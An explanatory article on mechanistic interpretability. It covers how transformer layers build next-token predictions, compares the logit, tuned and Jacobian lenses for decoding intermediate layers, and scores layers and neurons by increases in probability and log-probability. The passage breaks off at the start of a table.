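# Measuring how much each transformer layer contributes to a next-token prediction

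## How a transformer's layers produce a next-token prediction

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017 in which the text passes through a stack of similarly built layers. The prediction comes out only at the top of the stack. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, want to know how much each layer contributes to it. They use several scores to measure this, which can give different results for the same layer. Much of the difference comes from the arithmetic that turns the layers' outputs into probabilities.

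### The residual stream

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token. The model keeps one vector at every token position, and each layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Researchers usually say that a layer "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, and both phrases refer to matrix arithmetic.

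A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, passes it through learned matrices and adds the result at the current position. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model makes its prediction at the last token, "of". The embedding of "of" contains nothing about Rome or monuments, so "Colosseum" can affect the prediction only through attention.

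The other sublayer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

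Write h_l for the residual stream at one position after layer l, a_l for the attention output and m_l for the MLP output. Then

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

The model computes a_l from h_(l−1), and m_l from h_(l−1) + a_l, so the MLP's input already includes what attention has just added. In most current models each sublayer also normalises its input, but only the sublayer's own copy; the stream itself passes on unscaled. Applying the equation from the embedding h_0 up to the last layer L gives

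h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

The final vector is the sum of the embedding and every layer's output, so a later layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. The embedding's term runs straight to the output and can capture only which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

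A layer's term in the sum does not fully measure its contribution to the prediction, because the terms depend on one another. The output of layer 20 is a nonlinear function of everything that layers 1 to 19 added, so changing layer 5 also changes layer 20's term.

Some current models don't fit the one-stream equation either. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers that keeps four parallel streams. Before each sublayer, the model blends the four streams into one input vector. Afterwards, it mixes the streams with one another and adds a scaled copy of the sublayer's output to each. This method is a variant of hyper-connections, and *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several other recent large models use a simpler variant without the mixing. DeepSeek's method is still partly additive. The columns of its mixing matrices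 sum to one, so mixing doesn't change the sum of the streams, and each sublayer still adds a scaled copy of its output to that sum. But the scaling weights vary with the input, so a layer's raw output no longer shows how much the layer added. Much of the research on layer contributions has used the GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, which keep a single stream.

### From the last vector to probabilities

Two steps turn h_L into scores. Final normalisation rescales the vector. In the version called LayerNorm the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. This yields one score per token,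 its logit:

z_i = Norm(h_L) · u_i

where u_i is the column for token i. Normalisation removes the overall length of h_L, so a vector twice as long gives practically the same logits. It also ties the layers together once more: a layer that adds a long vector irrelevant to every candidate enlarges the divisor, and so shrinks what all the other layers add to the logits.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

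p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

with V the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens and the model produced these logits for the Colosseum prompt:

| Token | Logit | Probability | After adding 5 to every logit | After doubling every logit | After halving every logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 3 | 64.4% | 64.4% | 86.5% | 45.5% |
| Paris | 2 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
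| Milan | 1 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Oslo | 0 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(5), which cancels from the numerator and denominator. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) also proves the converse, that two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by a single constant. The ratio of two probabilities, p_i / p_j, equals exp(z_i − z_j), so the probabilities determine the differences between logits but not their overall level. A single logit therefore means little by itself. A layer that raises the logit of "Rome" by 5 does not change the prediction if it also raises every other logit by 5. For this reason, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) subtracts the average logit at each position before any analysis.

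Doubling the logits widens the gaps between them and so changes the probabilities, but it doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, because multiplying by a positive number and exponentiating both preserve order. The temperature setting in chatbot programming interfaces scales the logits in this way. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that all tokens become equally likely as the multiplier approaches zero, and that all the probability goes to the top token as the multiplier grows without bound, provided there is only one top token. A token's probability can therefore change considerably while its rank stays the same. In the table, for example, "Paris" drops to 11.7% in one column and rises to 27.6% in another but stays in second place throughout.

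Four quantities describe how a given token, the target token, stands in such a list:

- Its probability, p_t. All probabilities add up to one, so any gain for the target is a loss for other tokens.
- Its log probability, which is the natural logarithm of p_t and equals z_t minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. In the example "Rome" has −0.44 and "Paris" −1.44.
- Its rank, counting the most probable token as 1. (Some researchers count from 0.)
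- Its logit difference from a rival, z_t − z_r. The denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels, so the logit difference is also the difference between their log probabilities: "Rome" leads "Paris" by 1 on either count.

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the logit difference unchanged, but doubling the logits doubles it. The logit difference also requires a specific alternative token, and the choice of that token determines what the score measures. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) compares "has" with "have" to isolate how a model gets the number of a verb right. A layer that makes both forms more likely by the same factor scores zero, which is appropriate for studying grammatical agreement. The same score would miss that layer's role in making the model expect a verb at all.

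### Which token is the correct one?

Papers often track "the correct token", which can mean three different things. Suppose a researcher gives a model the first five words of the sentence "The capital of Australia is not Sydney". The true next token, the one in the text, is "not". The factually correct answer is "Canberra". The model's own final choice, the token with the highest probability at the output, could be either of these or another token, such as "a".

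When the target is the true next token, a layer's score measures how much that layer helps the model predict text. Training uses the same target, since the loss is the negative log probability of the true next token, averaged over many positions. The true next token at a single position can be close to arbitrary, like the "not" in the example.

When the target is the model's final choice of token, a score measures how the layers arrived at that output, whether or not the output was good. This needs no labelled data, but it introduces a selection effect because the target ends at rank 1 by definition. If the target did not start at rank 1, some layer must have moved it up, so an average over many prompts will show the target climbing towards the top even where the climb has nothing to do with accuracy.

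The target for studying what a model knows is the right answer, which the researcher has to supply and the model may never rank first. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, describe a case where it matters a great deal whether the target is the right answer or the model's final choice. They gave models a few worked examples before the real question, some sets with correct answers and some with wrong ones, and decoded predictions from intermediate layers. The two kinds of prompt led to similar behaviour in the early layers. The behaviour diverged at a "critical layer", after which accuracy on prompts with wrong examples fell steadily. If the right answer loses its lead this way, the late layers score negatively when it is the target, but positively when the target is the model's final choice.

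### Three questions about one layer

The word "contribution" causes more trouble than "correct", because it covers questions that need different experiments.

A researcher can see what is readable after a layer by converting h_l, the stream at that point, into scores over the vocabulary. The simplest way is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding early. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this as pausing the computation partway. The scores reflect everything that has accumulated in the stream so far, so to credit a single layer the researcher has to subtract the scores before it from the scores after it.

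Direct logit attribution measures a layer's direct effect on the target token's logit, which is the part that reaches the output without passing through any later layer. It multiplies only what the layer itself adds, a_l + m_l, by the target's column of the unembedding, which gives that layer's term in the final logit.

Researchers can also measure a layer's contribution by removing or replacing its output, running the rest of the model, and comparing the new prediction with the original. The difference is the layer's total effect, because it includes how later layers respond to the changed input.

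*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a toy circuit for which different measures of a layer's contribution disagree sharply. An imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". A prediction read out after the first layer need not be "Prize", and the head adds nothing directly to that token's logit. Yet the completion fails if the researcher replaces the head's output with its output on random words. Conversely, a layer can directly raise the target's logit a lot and still seem dispensable when removed, because later components partly compensate for its absence.

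In real models too, the length of the vector a layer adds can understate the layer's effect on the prediction. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school mathematics problems. It defines a layer's contribution as the vector it adds, a_l + m_l, and measures its length relative to the residual stream. By this measure, the second half of the model contributes much less than the first, apart from the last few layers. But skipping a layer in the second half changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier one, and the logit lens showed intermediate predictions beginning to approach the final one only around the middle of the stack. Ten problems is a small sample, though the main pattern also appeared in other Llama and Qwen models.

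After fixing the target token and settling on one of the three questions, a researcher still has to choose between probability, log probability, rank and logit difference. This choice can be awkward because a layer can change the target's rank without changing its probability. For example, the target moves from second place to first if the former leader loses enough probability to lower-ranked tokens. The rise in the target's probability is then zero, even though the layer has changed which token the model would pick at that point.

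## Decoding a prediction from an intermediate layer

Probability, log probability, rank and logit difference are all calculated from scores for tokens in the vocabulary, and the model computes those scores only after its last layer. To track the target token through earlier layers, researchers use a rule, called a lens, that converts a layer's output vector into scores. The three main lenses can produce very different scores from the same vector.

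### The logit lens

The simplest lens needs no training. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, stores the residual stream vector h_l at the position of interest, and applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to it:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(Norm(h_l) · U)

where U is the unembedding matrix. Doing this at every layer gives a series of distributions that ends in the model's real output.

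Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the final vector is h_l plus everything the later layers add, and that the logit lens sets those additions to zero. The reading at layer 20 is therefore the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the layers above 20.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), and tested it on text from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The model was the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, stream vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Readings from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes crude guesses with the right part of speech. They improved with depth, and many of the wrong ones were plausible. For example, after "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers gave "enormous" and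 "massive". After "aut", the reading was "oreceptor" before it settled on the correct "oregressive". After "175", some intermediate layers gave "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma and the actual next token was "billion".

nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final choice. By the middle layers it had usually climbed close to the top, often without yet being first. A further measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole distributions p and q:

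D(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens of p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as q assigns less probability to the tokens that are likely under p. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. When the post compared each layer's distribution with the final output, the distribution made one large jump at the first layer and then approached the output smoothly. The post first concluded that GPT-2 discards the input token almost at once. Two readers suggested comparing with the input instead, and the jump was then far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The first conclusion came partly from the choice of measure, since KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first.

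The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate the stream vector at every layer and undo the rotation before using it. Its predictions would be exactly the same, but the unembedding could not decode its intermediate vectors. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the coordinates alone is easiest to learn. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons describe a tendency, and some models follow it much less closely than GPT-2.

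### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even with a fix nostalgebraist proposed in 2021, which keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers between it and layer l. The lens also did badly on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, where the top token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. For example, after "The Colosseum is in the city of", the top token would be "of". The vector at such a layer still resembles the input token's embedding, so the unembedding gives that token a high score. A researcher who took this score as a prediction would conclude that the model predicts the word will repeat.

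Bias is a less visible problem. Belrose and colleagues call a lens unbiased if its average probability for each token, over a large body of text, matches the final layer's. They measured bias as the KL divergence between the two average distributions. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

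Bias this large undermines a common description of the readings as a belief that the model updates layer by layer as evidence comes in. A rational agent's beliefs don't move in a predictable direction. If you expect to hold a probability of 4% tomorrow, you should hold 4% today. Suppose that the logit lens at layer 10 gives "the" a probability of 1% on average, while the final layer gives it 4%, which matches how often "the" comes next. At layer 10's odds, a ticket that pays one dollar if the next token is "the" would cost one cent on average. Someone who bought a ticket at every position, without reading the text, would make an average profit of three cents per ticket.

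The argument rules out one interpretation of the readings, but it doesn't show a flaw in the model, which never uses the logit lens distribution. The bias does matter for scoring layers. In the example, the probability of "the" rises on average between layer 10 and the output for every kind of prompt, so part of the rise on any one prompt may come from the lens becoming less biased with depth. A good lens also needs more than a lack of bias, since a rule that always returned the average frequency of each token, whatever the vector, would be unbiased but useless.

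Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to several causes. Later layers may add something whose average is far from zero, in which case the model relies on a constant that the logit lens leaves out. A few entries of the stream vector also vary enormously, more at some layers than at others. In Pythia 12B, two such entries appear at layer 4. Even with these entries removed, the statistical pattern of the vectors drifts with depth, so the farther apart two layers are, the more differently they represent information.

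### The tuned lens

Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a learned correction:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l and the vector b_l together form an affine map. A_l converts the coordinates of layer l into those the unembedding uses, and b_l stands in for the average of what the later layers would have added. The researcher leaves the model unchanged and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the KL divergence of the lens's output from the model's final distribution, averaged over many positions in ordinary text.

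The maps are trained to match the model's own output because maps trained on the true next tokens might learn things about text that the model hasn't learned. Training starts from the identity map, which leaves the vector unchanged, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained a full set of maps in less than an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

On Pythia models of many sizes and on GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity at every depth and much lower bias than the logit lens. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a distribution gives to the true next token, so lower is better.) The team also used the tuned lens to repeat the experiment by Halawi and colleagues, in which the worked examples contain wrong answers, on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The logit lens had been too inaccurate on those models to attempt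 this. Accuracy again peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the output.

A lens can predict better without relying on the same information as the model. To test whether the tuned lens does rely on the same information, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the stream whose erasure changed the lens's output most, where erasing means replacing the vector's component along that direction with its average value. Then they searched for the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they erased each direction in the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that had more influence on the lens's output also tended to have more influence on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that was influential in the lens but unimportant in the model. The directions with the least influence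 on the lens still had some effect on the model, so the lens misses some of what later layers respond to.

Training a lens to agree with the model's output has a drawback, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's learned matrix was practically the identity, and when they removed the added vector b_l, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave nearly the same readings. The tuned lens's advantage at those depths therefore came from b_l, which is the same for every prompt. Much like the rule that always returns token frequencies, this constant makes the readings less biased and more accurate on average, but it contains no information about the particular prompt.

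In later layers, the tuned lens tended to go straight to the final answer. On one prompt, the model had to work out an intermediate step, "Mars", before answering "red", and the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards. "Mars" appeared at some layers, but ranked lower. A map trained to match the output can reduce its training loss by predicting the output from any early clue, including the kind of word the prompt calls for. This isn't a problem for a researcher who wants to know when the answer became predictable, but it can mislead one who wants to know what the vector contained at that point.

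### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built their own lens from cause and effect inside the model. Take the stream vector at layer l and position t, and change one of its numbers slightly. The remaining layers turn this into a change in the final vector at the same position and, through attention, at every later position. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change: entry (i, j) gives how fast number i of the final vector changes as number j of the earlier vector does. The lens uses an average of many such matrices:

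J_l = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

JacobianLens(h_l) = softmax(Norm(J_l h_l) · U)

Here t is the position of the vector and t′ is the position where its effect appears. If J_l is the identity, the formula reduces to the logit lens. In the paper, J_l is an average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, which gives one fixed matrix per layer.

Averaging over prompts separates a representation's general effect on the output from its effect in one context. Strengthening the representation of "big" would make the word "big" more likely in most texts, but it might make "small" more likely in a prompt that asks for the opposite of "big". Over a large and varied sample, effects that depend on a particular task mostly average out, leaving the tendency to output the word itself. Averaging over later positions matters because a model may represent something several tokens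 before outputting it, or without ever outputting it.

A high score for a token therefore means that vectors like this one make the model more likely, across many contexts, to produce the token now or later, so the score isn't a forecast of the next token. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". From lower to higher layers, the top tokens went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". The reading changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the last few layers.

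Other prompts showed the same division by depth. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they are often topics or intermediate results, and after that they converge on the next token. All three lenses agree in those last layers, as expected, because little computation is left to correct for.

To compare the lenses, the team assembled six sets of prompts that each required a known intermediate concept, one that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step recall and word association, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

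When Gurnee and colleagues instead measured agreement with the model's own next-token distribution, the order was nearly reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. They regard the Jacobian lens's weaker agreement as a feature, since they did not design it to anticipate the output.

That ranking helps explain a result on GPT-2 medium, a small model. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a blog post by a research engineer, reports that the raw Jacobian lens also agreed less well with the model's next-token output than the logit lens did. The post attributes this to a few dominant directions in J_l, which amplified their part of the vector about ten times as strongly as the plain residual path did and favoured grammar and punctuation over content. Replacing J_l with J_l + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is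 a number chosen by the researcher, raised agreement at all layers. At layer 12 it reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

Some of that recovery is automatic, because normalisation removes the overall scale and so the repaired lens turns into the logit lens as λ grows. Only the result at layer 12 suggests that the Jacobian added something, and it comes from one model and one metric, with some samples as small as 32. Since the metric was next-token agreement, the test also doesn't show whether the lens can find intermediate concepts in a model of that size.

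Independent evidence on larger models also favours the Jacobian lens, but by a smaller margin. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied both lenses to Minerva-7B and counted the prompts on which each detected a token that the model held back from its answer. The Jacobian lens succeeded on slightly more prompts in every band of depth, including 25 against 21 between 61% and 94% of the model's depth and 14 against 12 in the first third. On this task, the logit lens would have given most of the same results without computing Jacobians.

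The early layers remain hard to interpret, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the lens fails there or the model has nothing of this kind to find. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical reason to suspect the lens. They treat J_l as an attempt to predict the average of the present and future final vectors, y, from h_l with a linear rule. The rule with the smallest squared error has the slope

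W = Cov(y, h_l) · Cov(h_l)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. If the values of h_l follow a Gaussian distribution, W equals the average Jacobian exactly. Real stream vectors are not exactly Gaussian, which makes the two differ, and no linear rule can reproduce the curvature in what the later layers compute. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink towards the output. They are largest in the early layers, where noise in the readings may come from the approximation.

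The result also suggests that the Jacobian lens is closer to an ordinary regression than its construction implies. The likeness is limited because the theorem treats the final vectors as a function of one stream vector, while in a transformer they also depend on the streams at other positions. A regression on real text includes the effect of those streams to the extent that they correlate with h_l, whereas the Jacobian holds them fixed.

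The averaging over positions is less even than the formula implies. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small share of pairs dominates. Many of these pairs link a position to itself, which favours the next token, and others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Building the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs improved it: a required intermediate concept ranked in the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7. Leaving out each position's effect on itself made the lens worse at both predicting the next token and finding the concepts. So there is not yet a clean way to separate the next-token prediction from the intermediate concepts in the lens's reading.

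The vocabulary also limits these methods. Barez and colleagues note that the Jacobian lens, like the other two, works mainly on single tokens. A concept such as "prompt injection" can appear only as separate words, so the reader has to notice that they belong together. Some readings at middle layers also make no sense to people, and Gurnee and colleagues have not worked out whether these are noise or content that has no single-token name.

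### Comparing readings from two layers

The three lenses pass different vectors to the same normalisation and unembedding, and so they answer different questions.

| Lens | Vector it passes on | Question that the reading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h_l | What would the model predict if it skipped all later layers? |
| Tuned lens | A_l h_l + b_l | What is the best guess at the final output that an affine map can make from this vector? |
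| Jacobian lens | J_l h_l | Which tokens does a vector like this make more likely, now or later, on average across contexts? |

The choice of lens can change which layer appears to produce a prediction. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model completes "best of times" with "worst". With the logit lens, the relevant activity appeared only in the last three layers, 9 to 11, and everything earlier looked like noise. With the tuned lens, it appeared six layers sooner in the same model on the same text. A researcher using the logit lens would have credited the last layers with the whole step from "best" to "worst", though they may have been partly converting an existing result into output coordinates.

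The choice of lens can reverse the sign of a correlation. Belrose and colleagues expected that examples Pythia 12B learned late in training would also need more layers before the top token stopped changing. On a task of judging whether two questions have the same meaning, the rank correlation between learning time and layers needed was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the stronger correlation on eight of eleven tasks.

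With the tuned lens, the difference between the readings before and after a layer contains more than that layer's work. Write x_l = A_l h_l + b_l for the corrected vector. Since h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l,

x_l − x_(l−1) = A_l (a_l + m_l) + (A_l − A_(l−1)) h_(l−1) + (b_l − b_(l−1))

The first term is what the layer added, converted to output coordinates. The other two come from replacing one learned map with the next. Suppose layer 12 adds nothing on some prompt, so h_12 equals h_11. The logit for "Rome" might be 1.0 higher than the logit for "Paris" under the map for layer 11, and 1.4 higher under the map for layer 12. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "Rome" would rise from 73% to 80%. The score would attribute this increase of seven percentage points to layer 12, although it comes entirely from the change of map.

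The Jacobian lens has the same problem because J_l changes from layer to layer, although this lens has no added vector. The logit lens avoids the problem by using the same map at every layer. However, the difference in its output across a layer still includes that layer's effect on the normalisation divisor, and a layer that only converts information into output coordinates is credited with producing it.

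Researchers can avoid this by applying the same tuned map to the vectors on both sides of the layer. The last two terms then vanish, leaving A_l (a_l + m_l), apart from normalisation. Belrose and colleagues found that a map trained for one layer usually works on its neighbours with only a modest rise in perplexity, so the readings should stay usable. Researchers still have to choose between the two neighbouring maps, which may give somewhat different scores.

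### Readable information and used information

If "Paris" ranks first at some layer, the vector has a large component along the "Paris" column of the unembedding, compared with the columns of other tokens. Later layers receive the vector through their own matrices, which may or may not respond to that component. Even if they don't, the component stays in the sum and counts towards the final logit, unless a later layer adds its negative. A token decoded at an intermediate layer can therefore affect the output directly without affecting what later layers compute.

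For this reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats logit lens readings only as evidence about representation. The paper studies looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, on tasks where every correct intermediate value has its own token. A high probability for that token shows that the stream has aligned with the value. To test whether the model later uses the value, the researchers altered the vectors and observed the effect on the result.

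The model can also have information that the lens doesn't show. In the GPT-2 experiments, nostalgebraist gave the model a text that contained "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the token ranked low until the last layers. The model must have kept enough information to copy the rare word, but in a form or at a position where the lens did not reveal it as a prediction.

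Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) make both points about the logit lens in *PatchLens* and combine the lens with an intervention. In an example from their browser tool, they ran a model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and used the lens to read the vector at "Tower" in layer 20, where "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. They then copied that vector into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The vector therefore contained enough information to change the answer, but the part readable as "France" may not have been responsible, because they copied the whole vector, including everything the lens did not display.

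The Jacobian lens comes closer to measuring whether later layers use a vector, because it is based on the vector's effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by removing each lens's direction for an intermediate concept from the residual stream. On the multi-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output distribution about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either other lens's direction. But J_l is an average over other texts and describes only small changes, so a token can score highly on a prompt where the later layers don't use it. To show that they do use it, a researcher has to change the vector on that prompt and run the rest of the model.

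## Scoring a layer by the rise in the target token's probability

The most direct way to score a layer is to read the target token's probability before and after it and subtract. Write p_t(h) for the probability that the logit lens gives the target token t when a researcher applies it to a vector h. Layer l then has two possible scores:

probability increase = p_t(h_l) − p_t(h_(l−1))

log-probability increase = log p_t(h_l) − log p_t(h_(l−1))

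A layer's score can be the plain increase in the target token's probability, in percentage points, or the increase in its log-probability, which depends on the ratio of the probabilities before and after the layer. A layer that raises the probability from 1% to 2% and one that raises it from 40% to 80% both double it, so both have a log-probability increase of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, even though their plain increases are 1 and 40 percentage points.

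Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed the logarithmic version for sublayers and single neurons as well as whole layers. Each sublayer's score starts from the stream as that sublayer receives it:

attention: log p_t(h_(l−1) + a_l) − log p_t(h_(l−1))

MLP: log p_t(h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l) − log p_t(h_(l−1) + a_l)

The two add up to the layer's score. For neurons, the formula relies on the structure of the MLP. Its output m_l is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by a number c_k that depends on the prompt (the neuron's activation). The score for neuron k, with vector v_k, is

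log p_t(h_(l−1) + a_l + c_k v_k) − log p_t(h_(l−1) + a_l)

so each neuron is alone against the same starting vector. Attention heads split into neurons in a similar way.

### A rising logit and a falling probability

Two simpler scores, the target's logit and its rank when the lens decodes a neuron's vector by itself, depend only on what the neuron adds. Yu and Ananiadou use a four-token vocabulary to show what such scores leave out. Their formulas omit the final normalisation, so the logits of a sum of vectors are the sums of the vectors' logits. In their example, the stream starts with logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which give the fourth token a probability of 0.64.

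| Added to the logits | New logits | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.93 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 7, 4, 5, 6 | 0.64, 0.03, 0.09, 0.23 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | −5, 0, 1, 2 | 0.00, 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |

When a neuron adds 3, 1, 1, 1, the fourth token's logit rises from 4 to 5 but its probability falls from 0.64 to 0.53, because the first token's logit rises more. Adding 6, 4, 4, 4 produces the same probabilities, although it raises the fourth token's logit by four times as much. In the last row, the fourth token's logit drops by 2 but its probability rises slightly.

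The logarithm makes the arithmetic easy to follow, because the softmax denominator becomes a term to subtract:

log-probability increase = change in the target's logit − change in the log of the denominator

For the fourth token in the third row, this is 1 − 1.19 = −0.19. The score is zero when both terms grow equally, even if the other tokens change order. The denominator depends on every logit already in the stream, so the same neuron can raise the target token's probability on one prompt and lower it on another.

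### Zeroing the ten top-scored neurons

Yu and Ananiadou tested which score picks out neurons that matter, using TriviaQA questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept only the cases where the correct answer, which was the target, ranked among the model's top ten tokens and ahead of every other word of its type. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they ranked the MLP neurons by one of eight scores, set the parameters of the ten highest-ranked neurons to zero and ran the model again. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer afterwards.

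| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (no neurons zeroed) | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Log-probability increase | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Probability increase | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log probability of the target, decoded from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Activation size divided by the target's rank in the neuron's vector | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| One divided by that rank | 5.8% | 18.1% |
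| Length of the neuron's vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation size times length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Zeroing only ten of Llama-7B's about 350,000 MLP neurons more than halved the correct answer's probability. The big gap in the table is between scores that involve the target token and scores that ignore it. Zeroing the most active neurons even made the correct answer slightly more likely, probably because many of them promote other tokens.

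The logarithmic score beat the plain one by much less, 0.8 percentage points on Llama-7B and 0.3 on GPT2-large. It also did better on the other two outcomes, the average log probability and the average of one divided by the answer's rank. This is decent evidence for using the logarithm to choose neurons in these two models, but weaker evidence about whole layers, which the experiment didn't remove.

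The test and the score also measure different kinds of contribution. The score is taken at one point in the stack, while zeroing a neuron at every position measures its total effect.

Scoring by probability increase alone would miss neurons that have large total effects without directly raising the target token's probability. Yu and Ananiadou looked for "query neurons" in the shallow and middle MLP layers, which help activate the high-scoring attention neurons further up. Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons for each sentence cut the answer's probability by about 95% in both models, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons cut it by about 1%. Most of the query neurons they decoded had no recognisable connection to the answer.

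### Why the logarithm reaches further back

In Llama-7B, the neurons with the largest plain increases in the target token's probability were in layers 23 to 31, the deepest part of the model. The top neurons by logarithmic score also included some from as early as layer 17.

Much of this comes from the shape of the softmax. Suppose a layer raises the target's logit slightly and leaves all other logits alone. The target's probability p then grows at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of logit, and its log probability grows at a rate of 1 − p. When p is tiny, the first rate is close to zero and the second is close to one. The next table shows the effect of a logit increase of 1 at different starting points.

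| Target's probability before | After | Probability increase | Log-probability increase |
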